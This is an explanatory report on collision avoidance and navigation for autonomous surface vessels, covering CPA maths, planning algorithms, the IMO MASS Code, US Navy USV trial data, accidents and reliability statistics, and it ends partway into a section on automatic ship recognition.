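Most collision-avoidance software begins by calculating the CPA and the time left before the vessels reach it. Let **r** be the other vessel's position relative to own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to own ship, meaning its velocity minus own ship's. At steady course and speed, the relative position after a time *t* is **r** + **v***t*, and the square of the distance is:

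*D*² = |**r**|² + 2*t*(**r**·**v**) + *t*²|**v**|²

Here **r**·**v** is the dot product: multiply the two eastward parts, multiply the two northward parts, and add the results. The distance is smallest when the rate of change of *D*², which is 2(**r**·**v**) + 2*t*|**v**|², equals zero. That gives:

time to CPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

A negative answer means the vessels have already passed their closest point. Substituting a positive answer for *t* in **r** + **v***t* gives the CPA.

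Suppose own ship is heading north at 20 knots. Another ship is 3 nautical miles east and 4 miles north of it, heading west at 15 knots. With the eastward component first, **r** = (3, 4) and **v** = (−15, 0) − (0, 20) = (−15, −20). Then **r**·**v** = −45 − 80 = −125, and |**v**|² = 225 + 400 = 625. The time to CPA is 125/625 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. In that time the other ship travels 3 miles west and own ship travels 4 miles north, so they reach the same spot and the CPA is zero.

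An officer could notice this danger without arithmetic, because the other ship stays on a bearing of 037° as it gets closer. Under Rule 7, a steady bearing is a sign of collision risk.

The other ship is on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way. If own ship turns 60° to starboard, onto a course of 060°, its velocity becomes (17.3, 10) and the relative velocity becomes (−32.3, −10). The CPA increases to about 2.9 miles, and own ship passes behind the other. A turn of only 10° would increase the CPA to about half a mile and might go unnoticed on the other ship.

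Each minute that own ship waits before making the 60° turn also reduces the CPA by about a quarter of a mile, so a turn made 6 minutes before the collision gives about 1.5 miles. These figures assume that a ship can turn instantly, so the real margins are smaller.

A 60° turn to port would increase the CPA further, to about 3.8 miles, but it would take own ship across the other's bow. Software that only maximised the CPA would choose this turn. Following the COLREGs can mean a smaller CPA, but it makes the vessels' movements more predictable, which matters most when both are manoeuvring. If two ships meet head-on and one turns right while the other turns left, both move to the same side and can still collide.

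### Velocity obstacles

The velocity-obstacle method finds all the velocities that would lead to a collision and rules them out together. The program treats its own vessel as a point and enlarges the other ship by the vessel's size plus a safety margin. It then draws the two lines from that point that just touch the enlarged ship. If the vessel's velocity relative to the other ship points between these lines, the two will come too close.

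In the worked example, a margin of 1 mile gives a cone extending 11.5° either side of the 037° bearing. On the original course, own ship's relative velocity points along the cone's centre line. After a 10° turn it points to 043°, still inside the cone. On the 060° course it points to 073°, well outside the cone.

Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, used this method to avoid both ships and shallow water. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, supported the work. The program draws a cone only for vessels whose CPA and time to CPA fall below set limits. Of the velocities that remain, it chooses the one closest to the velocity it would use in an empty sea:

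minimise |**v** − **v**ref|, subject to the limits from ships, shoals, rules and top speed

The program applies the COLREGs by choosing which edge of the cone to pass. If the encounter requires a turn to starboard, it allows only velocities beyond the starboard edge. Each vessel then adds one straight-line limit, which makes the problem quick to solve, taking about 0.65 milliseconds on average and under 6 milliseconds at worst. To allow for sensor error, the program enlarges the other ship by the largest expected error in its position and widens the set of forbidden velocities by the largest expected error in its velocity. The allowance matters because, in the worked example, a 5° error in the other ship's course would shift the predicted CPA by nearly 300 metres.

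Shallow water is harder to handle because shoals have irregular outlines. Patil and colleagues cover each shoal with a few circles, which the program can treat as stationary ships. Four circles were enough for each of two sample shoals, but they also covered navigable water equal to about 30 per cent of the shoal's area. Placing the circles more finely reduced this to about 25 per cent. The excess is a harmless safety margin in open water but could close off the only usable route in a narrow channel. The circles also come from a chart, so they protect the vessel only while its estimated position is accurate, and a spoofed position would misplace every shoal relative to the vessel.

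All the results come from two simulated scenarios in which every vessel moved at about 19 knots. In the first, the vessel met one ship head-on beside a shoal and passed it at a distance of 552 metres. In the second, it met one ship head-on and another crossing from starboard, with three shoals nearby, and its closest pass was 597 metres. The second scenario was easier than it sounds, because the starting positions in the paper would have taken the crossing ship past at about 700 metres even if nobody had turned. The starboard turn required for the head-on ship also took the vessel behind the crossing one, so its duties to the two ships never conflicted. Neither scenario required the vessel to overtake, or to hold its course as the stand-on vessel.

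The method's main weakness is its assumption that other vessels will keep their present velocity. With many ships nearby, the cones may also leave no safe velocity. In that case, Patil and colleagues' program brings the vessel to a stop. Rule 8 allows this, but a heavy ship takes time to stop, and a stationary vessel in a busy lane is an obstacle to other ships.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans further ahead. A model of the vessel predicts its movement over the next few minutes under many possible sequences of rudder and engine orders. The program gives each sequence a cost and carries out the first step of the cheapest. It repeats the calculation moments later with fresh tracks. A simple cost might be:

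cost = *a* × (distance off route) + *b* × (collision risk) + *c* × (rule breaches) + *d* × (rudder and engine use)

Because the model includes the vessel's momentum, the program doesn't plan turns that the vessel cannot make. The program usually applies the COLREGs by penalizing maneuvers that break them, such as turning to port in a head-on encounter. It can then break a rule when obeying it would cause a collision, as Rule 2 permits. If the weight *c* is too small compared with *a*, the vessel may cut across another ship's bow to save distance. If *c* is too large compared with *b*, the vessel may keep following a rule even as a collision develops.

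MPC can also require a lot of computation. A program that considers 13 course changes at three speeds must compare 39 options. If it also considers a second change later, it must compare 1,521. Patil and colleagues note that the load can rise significantly with denser traffic and longer predictions, the conditions in which planning ahead is most useful.

Many planners assume that other vessels will hold their course. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes a planner that predicts how the other vessel will respond. Two vessels running it, each updating its plan ten times a second, completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters with no collisions or rule violations. In one head-on encounter, each vessel planned to make half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would make the rest. In one crossing,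 the give-way vessel turned to starboard within about two seconds of the stand-on vessel starting to move. The stand-on vessel kept its course, and the encounter was over in 15 seconds.

That is good evidence that two vessels with the same planner can cooperate, but weaker evidence about mixed traffic, because each vessel was predicting the behaviour of software identical to its own. Twenty encounters is also a small sample. A planner that failed in one encounter out of ten would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing twenty without a failure.

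### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to steer by trial and error in a simulator. It receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, and adjusts its choices to increase its total score. Designers can encode the COLREGs by rewarding moves that comply, blocking moves that don't, or leaving the program to learn from collisions alone. Patil and colleagues point to two drawbacks: the method needs a lot of training data, and it is hard to see why the trained program makes a particular choice.

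Sim2Sea, the system that Cui and colleagues built for a 17-ton vessel, chooses among 18 headings at each step. It gains points for approaching and reaching its destination, and loses them for collisions, delay and getting too close to obstacles. Before each choice, a velocity-obstacle check blocks any heading that would lead to a collision within a short period. Cui and colleagues compared the system with a plain velocity-obstacle program and with two other learning programs, one rewarded for avoiding velocity obstacles and one for complying with the COLREGs. The simulated maps were 2 kilometres square, with three fixed and three moving obstacles.

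| Program | Reached goal, coast | Reached goal, port | Unsafe headings out of 18, coast | Unsafe headings out of 18, port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Learning with COLREG rewards | 83% | 77% | 1.96 | 0.92 |
| Learning with velocity-obstacle rewards | 77% | 47% | 2.24 | 1.28 |
| Plain velocity obstacles | 70% | 67% | 2.53 | 1.24 |

The number of unsafe headings measures how restricted the vessel's choice of course was, on average, at each decision. Sim2Sea did best on every measure. Cui and colleagues say the plain velocity-obstacle program scored poorly because it does not account for momentum or steering delays. But the percentages are consistent with about 30 runs per program on each map. If so, the gap between 93 and 83 per cent is three runs. Sim2Sea still failed in 7 to 10 per cent of runs, by colliding, leaving the map or running out of time.

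The scores also don't measure compliance with the COLREGs. Sim2Sea's reward and blocking check contain no explicit rule about who gives way, so a run could count as a success even if the vessel crossed another's bow. The moving obstacles followed fixed loops and never reacted, so the tests couldn't show whether such a move would confuse another crew.

The blocking check also operates at very short range. Cui and colleagues give five control steps as an example of how far ahead it checks. The real vessel made one decision a second at 10 knots, so five steps would cover about 26 metres. That might prevent a last-moment collision, but it is far too late to count as acting in ample time. Any earlier turn has to come from what the program learned in training.

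A program trained in simulation often fails at sea because real currents and steering delays differ from simulated ones. To address this, Cui and colleagues varied the simulated current between runs and added small errors to the sensor readings and commands. They also gave the program a short history of recent observations so it could estimate the vessel's drift. They then installed it on the real vessel with no further training, and the vessel reached its destinations smoothly and without a collision. A version trained without the variations steered in a constant zigzag, while one without the history steered erratically and hit obstacles.

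The trial is an advance for learned steering, since most earlier transfers used small craft in tanks or other sheltered settings. However, the coastlines and fixed obstacles were simulated over open water, so a mistake near them could not damage the vessel. The other ships were real, and the program detected them through their AIS broadcasts. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin, ready to take control. The trial showed that the program could handle a heavy vessel at sea, but the paper doesn't report the number of encounters with real ships, which would be needed to estimate a failure rate.

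### Where the rules are hard to turn into code

Collision avoidance is easiest when two power-driven vessels meet in clear weather and open water. The simulations and Sea Hunter's earlier trials suggest that software can carry out the duty the rules assign to each vessel. Extra vessels complicate this because the encounter rules describe vessels in pairs. Suppose a USV has one ship approaching from starboard and another from port, both on collision courses. It must give way to the first and hold its course for the second. A turn to starboard may avoid both ships, or it may put the USV in front of a third. The COLREGs don't rank these duties, so an officer relies on judgement and perhaps a radio call. Cui and colleagues observe that rule-based programs can become indecisive or overly cautious in such traffic.

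In a narrow channel, under Rule 9, a vessel shorter than 20 metres must not impede one that can navigate safely only within the channel. A small USV might therefore have to leave room for a tanker even when its position makes it the stand-on vessel. To tell whether the tanker is confined to the channel, the USV has to estimate how deep the tanker sits in the water and compare that with the depths on the chart.

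Software also needs numbers where the COLREGs give only words. Rule 14 covers vessels meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses, without defining "nearly". Patil and colleagues used 5° either side of dead ahead, while others have used 15°. If two USVs using these different limits met at an angle of 10°, one would treat the encounter as head-on and turn to starboard, while the other would treat it as a crossing and might hold its course. This disagreement is probably harmless, because one starboard turn may be enough to avoid a collision. But if each vessel uses private definitions, neither can fully predict what the other will do.

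"Ample time" is harder to define because it depends on the ships and the place. Twelve minutes is plenty for a patrol boat but may be too little for a loaded tanker in a crowded strait. A designer can set a threshold for each type of vessel and sea area, but a court judging a collision wouldn't have to follow it. Good seamanship is even harder to define. An experienced officer slows down near a small boat that might be swamped, and expects a ferry with its engines running to leave the quay. Designers can program many such examples but can't list them all in advance. Passing a fixed set of test encounters therefore can't establish full compliance with the COLREGs.

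People also break the rules. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites estimates that human error accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. This is a reason to expect that a USV will meet ships that fail to give way. Supporters of automation can also use the estimates to argue for replacing the crew, but such figures leave out the collisions that people prevented.

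Reversing the roles in the worked example shows how difficult this is for the stand-on vessel. Suppose the USV is the ship heading west, and the northbound ship, which should give way, does nothing. If half a mile is the smallest acceptable gap, the northbound ship could in theory wait until about two minutes before the collision and still turn in time. An early turn by the USV might clash with a late turn by the other ship, but waiting leaves the USV less room to escape. The right moment depends on how fast the other ship can turn and whether anyone on its bridge is paying attention, neither of which the USV can measure. A hostile boat could also exploit the rules by repeatedly approaching from starboard, making an obedient USV turn away each time and so pushing it off its route.

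### The MASS Code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The Code calls equipment or a process "autonomous" if its designers intended it to decide on control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and have verified that it can. It defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". This definition is broad enough to include a ship with a crew aboard whose software handles only collision avoidance.

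Every such ship must have a human master, who remains responsible for its safe operation whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but must be aboard if anyone else is. A ship may have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time. The master must approve the voyage plan and have the means to intervene. The override must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. If the ship leaves the conditions its designers approved it for, or loses its link to shore where it needs one, it must enter a fallback state planned in advance.

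These requirements would be difficult to meet on a naval USV in wartime. If an enemy jams the link, the master cannot intervene, and a fallback that suits a cargo ship, such as stopping to wait for instructions, could leave a warship exposed to attack.

The Code requires a MASS to comply with the COLREGs and gives it no privileges over other ships. It doesn't make the vague terms more precise. Changes of course or speed must be "timely", and remote operators must have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take over. A MASS must meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the Code sets no maximum collision rate. The applicant agrees with the flag state on how to show that the ship meets this standard. The approval process includes simulation, component tests and full-scale tests, which together provide more evidence than the algorithm studies do.

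The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), governments will first gather experience with it. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. That date may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group also ran out of time to plan how governments should collect and report their experience, so it postponed that work to the committee's December meeting.

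The Code does not cover warships, naval auxiliaries, other government ships on non-commercial service, or high-speed cargo craft. Navies can still choose to use its methods, and a builder that sells to both navies and commercial operators may find it convenient to use one set of tests. The planned binding version would not oblige navies to follow the Code unless it dropped this exclusion. Under the COLREGs, a naval USV has the same duties towards a ferry as an autonomous cargo ship has, but the Code's process for checking whether a ship can carry out those duties does not apply to it.

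## How reliable autonomous navigation has proved at sea

Naval USVs have no approval process like the MASS Code's, so the public evidence about them is mostly what navies and builders choose to release, usually announcements of completed voyages. A completed voyage is weak evidence of reliability by itself, because a boat can cross an empty ocean while engineers ashore correct its mistakes. It helps to know how many other vessels the boat met, who was watching and how often they stepped in. The fullest figures on all three come from a US Navy deployment in the Pacific in 2023.

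### Encounters and interventions in the Pacific

The prototypes Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Mariner and Ranger left southern California in August 2023 and returned in January 2024. Together they sailed 46,651 nautical miles and visited Japan and Australia, according to Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024). Each spent up to 50 days at sea at a time, "almost exclusively" in autonomous mode.

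DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing 'inappropriate' interactions at sea* reported results that Captain Scot Searles, who managed the Navy's programme for uncrewed vessels, gave at a conference. The vessels had at least 183 encounters in which the COLREGs applied. In more than 80 per cent, the software did what the Navy expected. In about half of the rest, it complied with the rules but did something surprising, which Searles compared to a self-driving car braking suddenly on a highway. The Navy judged its behaviour inappropriate in 14 encounters, about 8 per cent of the total. With a sample this small, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4 to 12 per cent.

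Not all of the 14 were dangerous. In one, another ship passed through a blind spot in the USV's sensors, and when it emerged, the vessel's master thought the USV reacted too slowly. In another, rough seas made one heading preferable, but on that heading the sensors produced more and more false contacts, which the USV kept turning to avoid. Some vessels had trouble returning to an assigned area or to their place beside another ship. Heavy rain also caused needless turns, because it could make the software register a wave or a cloud as a solid object.

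The water was mostly empty. If the 183 encounters cover the whole deployment, each vessel had about one every 255 miles, or roughly one a day at 10 knots. A ship in a busy strait may have several an hour, some of them at the same time.

People intervened 157 times during the exercise. Searles set aside 109 of these because they had nothing to do with autonomy. They involved faults in communications and command systems, or "matters of human convenience". That left 48 interventions of concern:

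| Cause | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | 17 |
| Manoeuvring decisions | 9 |
| Hull, machinery and electrical systems | 11 |
| Weather and other causes | 11 |

The 48 came to an average of one every 42 hours. Searles said perception and autonomy problems alone occurred about every four days, and that he was "still not happy" with the overall rate. The figures imply only about 2,000 hours of operation. The vessels would have had to average 23 knots to cover their whole distance in that time, so the counts probably come from part of the deployment.

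Excluding the 109 interventions makes sense for judging the software, but less so for judging an uncrewed ship. Some of the communications faults needed somebody aboard to find the problem, and might have ended the mission on an uncrewed vessel. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reported that safety personnel aboard the prototypes Mariner and Ranger disabled the vessels 13 times during the exercise. In all, people intervened 157 times, or about once every 13 hours, though not always out of necessity.

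The data are almost three years old, and the Navy has had time to fix many of these faults. It planned to add two new optical systems and AI to separate false contacts from real obstacles. But its 2026 announcements about Sea Hunter and Seahawk didn't include a comparable count, so we can't tell from them how much the rate has improved.

### Long voyages since then

*Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) reports that Lightfish, a small solar-powered USV, left South Carolina on 30 June 2025 and reached Portugal on 9 September. It covered about 4,000 miles in 71 days, averaging just over 2 knots, and nobody touched it on the way. On arrival it needed some fuel for its generator, a few minor repairs and a scrape to remove the barnacles.

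However, engineers and naval watch centres followed the boat around the clock through its cameras and live data, and different US fleets handed over control at least twice a day. Lieutenant Alexander Varon, a Navy officer who works on software for such craft, said that people underestimate "just how manned unmanned operations are". The crossing is good evidence that a small boat can survive the Atlantic and that several headquarters can share control of it. It is weaker evidence of independent navigation, because Hagen doesn't say how many ships the boat met or how many corrections came from shore.

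The T38 Devil Ray, an 11.5-metre twin-hulled boat made by the US company MARTAC, spent eight days at sea off California in 2026 and went about 400 nautical miles offshore without an escort. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops*, Spencer Holloway, the Navy official in charge, described the arrangement as "remote supervisory control". The boat steered around stationary and moving vessels in swells of 7 to 8 feet.

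The lack of an escort makes this a better test than most demonstrations, since no nearby crew could take over at once. But the boat averaged only about 4 knots and spent much of the time holding its position, according to the maker's press release in Naval News, *MARTAC T38 USV Executes 192-Hour Autonomous Mission 400 NM Offshore*. At its top speed of more than 50 knots, its software would have less than a tenth of the time to react. MARTAC says that steering around "multiple" vessels further demonstrated compliance with the COLREGs. Neither the company nor Holloway said how many vessels the boat avoided or how often the supervisors intervened.

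Larger USVs have gone farther. In 2021 the US prototype Nomad travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast, 98 per cent of it in autonomous mode, according to the Department of Defense. The remaining distance, about 88 nautical miles, included the Panama Canal, which Nomad passed through under manual control. A mile of empty ocean counts as much as a mile of canal in this percentage, so it can be very high even if people do all the difficult steering. The same caution applies to Sea Hunter's 2026 voyage from Pearl Harbor.

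Seahawk deployed with a carrier strike group on 8 October 2026, the first medium USV to do so. A week later the group was heading for the Middle East, as Vincent reported. The deployment shows that the Navy considers the vessel useful enough to take along, but not yet how reliable it is, because the announcement included no record of encounters, interventions or breakdowns. Crewed warships nearby can also warn Seahawk about traffic and send mechanics across, so even a trouble-free deployment would test only supervised navigation.

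The Navy is buying more crewless vessels without waiting for a long record at sea. In September 2026 it chose three contractors to build 30 medium USVs after a first phase of sea tests (Singsit, *US industry urged to 'build fast, build on time' after MUSV award*, 2026). Seven companies had begun taking their vessels to sea only that summer (The Maritime Executive, *Prototype Warfare*, 2026). One summer is long enough to expose a badly designed vessel, but too short to measure how often rare failures occur.

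### Civil ships

Civil ships could provide better evidence of how autonomous navigation handles traffic, because they often repeat the same coastal route. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* entered service on a short coastal run in 2022, at first with a crew aboard. That year the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* made a trial round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay, also with a crew aboard, though software did most of the steering. Both ships sailed in busier waters than the open Pacific, but their crews could take over immediately.

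Civil ships that use autonomous navigation normally have people supervising them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that commercial uses of autonomy were still fairly narrow. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2024), the International Maritime Organization held that a person should be in control of every autonomous ship or able to take control. This is sensible for safety, but it means that a clean record reflects the performance of both the software and the crew. Without a log of what the crew corrected, nobody can work out how the software would have performed alone.

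### Accidents

On 7 August 2024 a 16-foot autonomous boat hit a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water moments before the collision, which destroyed the scull. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the boat was undergoing a test that required its anti-collision system to be off. A reduced crew observing from another boat just to the north did not prevent the accident.

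The Baltimore collision therefore shows a failure in how people arranged and watched the test, not in collision-avoidance software, which was off. The observers were the only protection for anyone in the boat's path, and there were fewer of them than usual.

Three days later, a SeaTrac autonomous boat belonging to NOAA and a 45-foot pleasure craft collided near Monroe, Michigan. Rescuers towed them ashore still stuck together. The incident log from NOAA (2024) gives no cause, though the Coast Guard asked about the autonomous boat's lights and collision-avoidance system. Either vessel could have been at fault, so the collision does not establish a software failure.

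Two more accidents happened during US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025. On 23 June a support boat was towing a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a fast USV made by BlackSea Technologies, when the GARC suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water, but he was unhurt. Somebody had started the GARC's engine with an "inadvertent command", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The design shares the blame with the operator, because one mistaken command should not be enough to start the engine of a boat under tow.

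In July a USV made by Saronic stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side at high speed, rode over its deck and carried on. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites an anonymous person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of such software, but did not publicly blame the company.

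The moving boat's failure is more worrying than the stalled boat's. A USV that stops because of a fault is a nuisance, but stopping is often the safest response. The moving boat hit a stationary one, which is about the easiest kind of obstacle to calculate a CPA for. It may have failed to detect the stalled boat, detected it without turning, or been following a command that overrode its avoidance software. It isn't clear from public accounts which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

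An accident rate can't be calculated from four accidents without knowing how many hours such boats operate. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, so the fleet may have run for thousands of hours without incident. The accidents are more useful for identifying causes. Known contributors include a switched-off safety system, a stray command and poor communication between two companies' software, few of which a better steering algorithm would have prevented.

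### Engines that nobody aboard can repair

A clogged filter, a leaking pipe or a stopped generator can leave a USV adrift, whereas engineers on a crewed ship fix such small faults, often without much effect on the voyage. Machinery and electrical faults caused 11 of the 48 interventions of concern in 2023, or about one every 180 hours. At that rate, a vessel would have about a 2 per cent chance of going 30 days without such an intervention.

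The Congressional Research Service lists the reliability of propulsion on ocean crossings and the maturity of autonomy among the main issues that lawmakers have raised about large USVs. A law passed in December 2025 requires each new medium or large USV programme to demonstrate its main propulsion and electrical systems for 720 continuous hours without repair or maintenance. The Navy may not accept the vessels until they pass.

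This test is demanding by the standard of 2023, but the builder may carry it out on land with representative equipment, where waves don't shake the engine and barnacles don't slow the hull. A single pass could also be luck, since a system that breaks down every 720 hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing.

A second engine can keep a boat from drifting if the first fails. The T38 held its position for two days while running on one of its two diesel engines at a time. MARTAC did this to save fuel, and both engines were available, so the trial did not test recovery from a breakdown. A boat making 4 knots would still take about four days to get home from 400 miles out.

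In 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) judged the US Navy's minesweeping USV system "not operationally suitable", a rating that covers whether a system is reliable and maintainable enough for service. *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, part of DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, says the finding still stands. The Navy did no operational testing of the mine-clearing equipment that year, but in June 2025 it certified that ships carrying the equipment could replace its old minesweepers in the Middle East.

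### How little a clean run proves

Suppose a vessel fails at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour, whatever has happened before. Its chance of running for *T* hours without a failure is:

*P* = e^(−*λT*)

The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean run can be taken as the one that gives a 5 per cent chance of such a run. At that rate, *λT* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the failure rate *λ* is below 3/*T* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

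The T38's mission lasted 192 hours. Even if nothing went wrong, that is only long enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that failures happen less than once every 64 hours on average (3/192 per hour). The true rate could be much lower, but eight days is too short to show it. The table applies the same rule to longer periods, assuming no failures.

| Clean running time | Example | Failures come less often than one in |
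|---|---|---|
| 192 hours | The T38's mission | 64 hours |
| 720 hours | The new legal test of machinery | 240 hours |
| 1,704 hours | Lightfish's crossing | 568 hours |
| 30,000 hours | One vessel for nearly three and a half years | 10,000 hours |

How failure is defined matters as much as the number of hours. Nobody reported a collision on the T38's mission, but its supervisors may have had to step in. A boat that needed help with perception or steering every four days on average, as the 2023 prototypes did, would have about a 14 per cent chance of needing none in eight days. Even a mission with no interventions would therefore be only modest evidence that the software had improved.

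Leidos, which supplies the autonomy software for Sea Hunter and Seahawk, reports 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" and more than 200,000 nautical miles across several vessels, in Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). If "safe" means no serious collision, the rule of three would put such collisions below one in about 4,700 hours, but the release doesn't define the word. The total also spans more than ten years, so many of the hours were logged with software that Leidos has since replaced.

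Frequent software updates make this problem worse. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) criticises the Navy for finalising requirements too early and recommends developing autonomous systems in repeated cycles, as leading companies do. That is probably the right way to improve them, but each important software change weakens the case for counting hours that an older version ran. A navy has to test the new version, or at least show that the change could not have affected navigation.

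Hours are also a poor measure of collision risk, because a vessel alone on the ocean has nothing to collide with. Encounters with other vessels are a better measure, and the rule of three applies to them too. The software would have to handle about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. At the 2023 rate of one encounter every 255 miles, a fleet would have to sail about 765,000 miles, nearly four times Leidos's total. Testing in a busy strait would take much less time but put other ships at more risk. Simulation can supply thousands of encounters cheaply, but only of the kinds its designers thought to include.

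Assuming a constant failure rate overstates what short trials can show. Engines wear, salt corrodes connectors and barnacles build up, so a boat may be more likely to fail on its fiftieth day than on its fifth. Software faults tend to depend instead on the conditions a boat meets. The false contacts of 2023 came in clusters, in rough seas and on a particular heading. A boat could run for a month in calm weather without meeting the conditions that cause these faults, then fail several times in one night.

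### Readiness by setting

Navigation under remote supervision is close to mature in the open ocean. The Pacific deployment, Lightfish and the T38 all covered long distances in water where encounters were rare and there was usually plenty of time to react. On the nine-level readiness scale, level 8 seems fair for voyages of several weeks, and a successful deployment by Seahawk could justify level 9. For voyages lasting months without help, machinery is probably a bigger obstacle than steering. There is much less evidence that vessels can cross an ocean unsupervised, because people monitored all of these voyages.

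Autonomous navigation in coastal traffic merits about level 7 under close supervision. Prototypes have handled real encounters correctly most of the time, and civil trials have taken place in crowded waters with crews ready to step in. But the 8 per cent rate of inappropriate behaviour recorded in sparse Pacific traffic would be unacceptable in a shipping lane, where a vessel might have dozens of encounters a day. The rate may well be lower by now, and a navy should publish an updated figure before leaving such a vessel unsupervised near the coast.

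Harbours and rivers are harder still, and level 6 is a reasonable rating for a naval USV that has to enter unfamiliar ones. Distances are short, rowing boats and swimmers are difficult to detect, and stopping may block a channel. Nomad's operators sensibly took manual control for the Panama Canal, which suggests they did not trust the software to make the transit. A ferry or container ship that repeats one short route can reach a higher level sooner, because its designers can map every quay and rehearse every turn.

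Autonomous navigation is least proven in waters where an enemy jams signals, at perhaps level 5 or 6. Leidos says Seahawk has followed its waypoints without GPS and stayed on track when the signal returned, but gives no duration or position error. Jamming can also cut the link to the supervisors, on whom all the voyages above relied. The Corsair's rescue in the Strait of Hormuz took place in a region with heavy interference, but Vincent does not say whether the boat steered itself or had a working signal. A convincing trial would remove GNSS and the remote link together, in traffic, for longer than a boat can safely run on dead reckoning.

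## How software recognises ships as targets

*WUTDet* (2026), a collection of roughly 100,000 images for training navigation software, labels every vessel "ship", partly because small, distant ships show too little detail for anyone to label their type reliably. Automatic target recognition (ATR) has to determine the type, often from images with equally little detail.

### From an image to a class

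Recognition starts once detection software has drawn a box around an object. The program crops the image to that box, to reduce the influence of waves and neighbouring ships, and resizes the crop to a standard size. Resizing cannot add detail to the image. With a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, a frigate 120 metres long and 15 metres wide at 5 nautical miles would be about 24 pixels long side-on, but only 3 pixels wide bow-on.

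The program then extracts features, the measurable patterns that help to tell one type of ship from another. Older programs often compared the whole crop with stored pictures, or templates, of known ships. A common measure of the match is:

*score* = Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / √(Σ*xᵢ*² × Σ*yᵢ*²)

Here *xᵢ* is the brightness of a pixel in the crop and *yᵢ* is the brightness of the same pixel in the template, each minus the average brightness of its own picture. A perfect match scores 1, and an unrelated picture scores about 0. Template matching is easy to check, because an engineer can look at the template that matched best. But a ship looks different from every direction. Covering 100 classes of ship at intervals of 5 degrees would take 7,200 templates, and new deck cargo or a low sun could still prevent a good match.

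A neural network learns its features from labelled examples instead. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as a funnel or a gun turret. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class scores higher. The trained network recognises ships more reliably when the angle or light changes, provided the examples included such changes, but it is harder to find out why it assigned a particular class.

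Engineers can combine neural networks with hand-designed measurements, such as the direction of edges. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 49 studies of ship recognition in radar images. In several of them, adding such measurements improved a neural network's results, by 7 per cent in one case.

The network gives each class a raw score *a* and usually converts the scores into values that add up to 1:

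*pₖ* = e^(*aₖ*) / Σ e^(*aⱼ*)

If "frigate" has a raw score of 3, "tanker" 1 and "fishing boat" 0, the converted values are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These values only compare the classes the network was trained on, although they look like probabilities. A drilling rig would also get three values adding up to 1, and one of them might be high. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers put every object into one of their trained classes, while "open-set" methods are designed to reject unfamiliar objects as unknown.

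The program then applies a threshold to the score. In this example, it would report a frigate at a threshold of 0.8 and report that it was unsure at 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the program miss more real frigates. No setting avoids both errors unless every real frigate scores higher than everything else.

Finally, the program can combine several views of the same track. An unclear view of a ship's bow matters less if the ship later turns and shows its side. In one study that Awais and colleagues reviewed, a program learned to tell ship types apart better when given ten images of each ship from different times and angles. Nearly identical video frames would help much less.

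### What each sensor can reveal

Visible-light cameras record more of the details people use to recognise ships than other sensors do, such as the superstructure and sometimes a flag or hull number. Thermal cameras show a ship's warm funnel and engine spaces but little of its markings. Ripples, clouds and wakes easily cause false and missed detections, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026).

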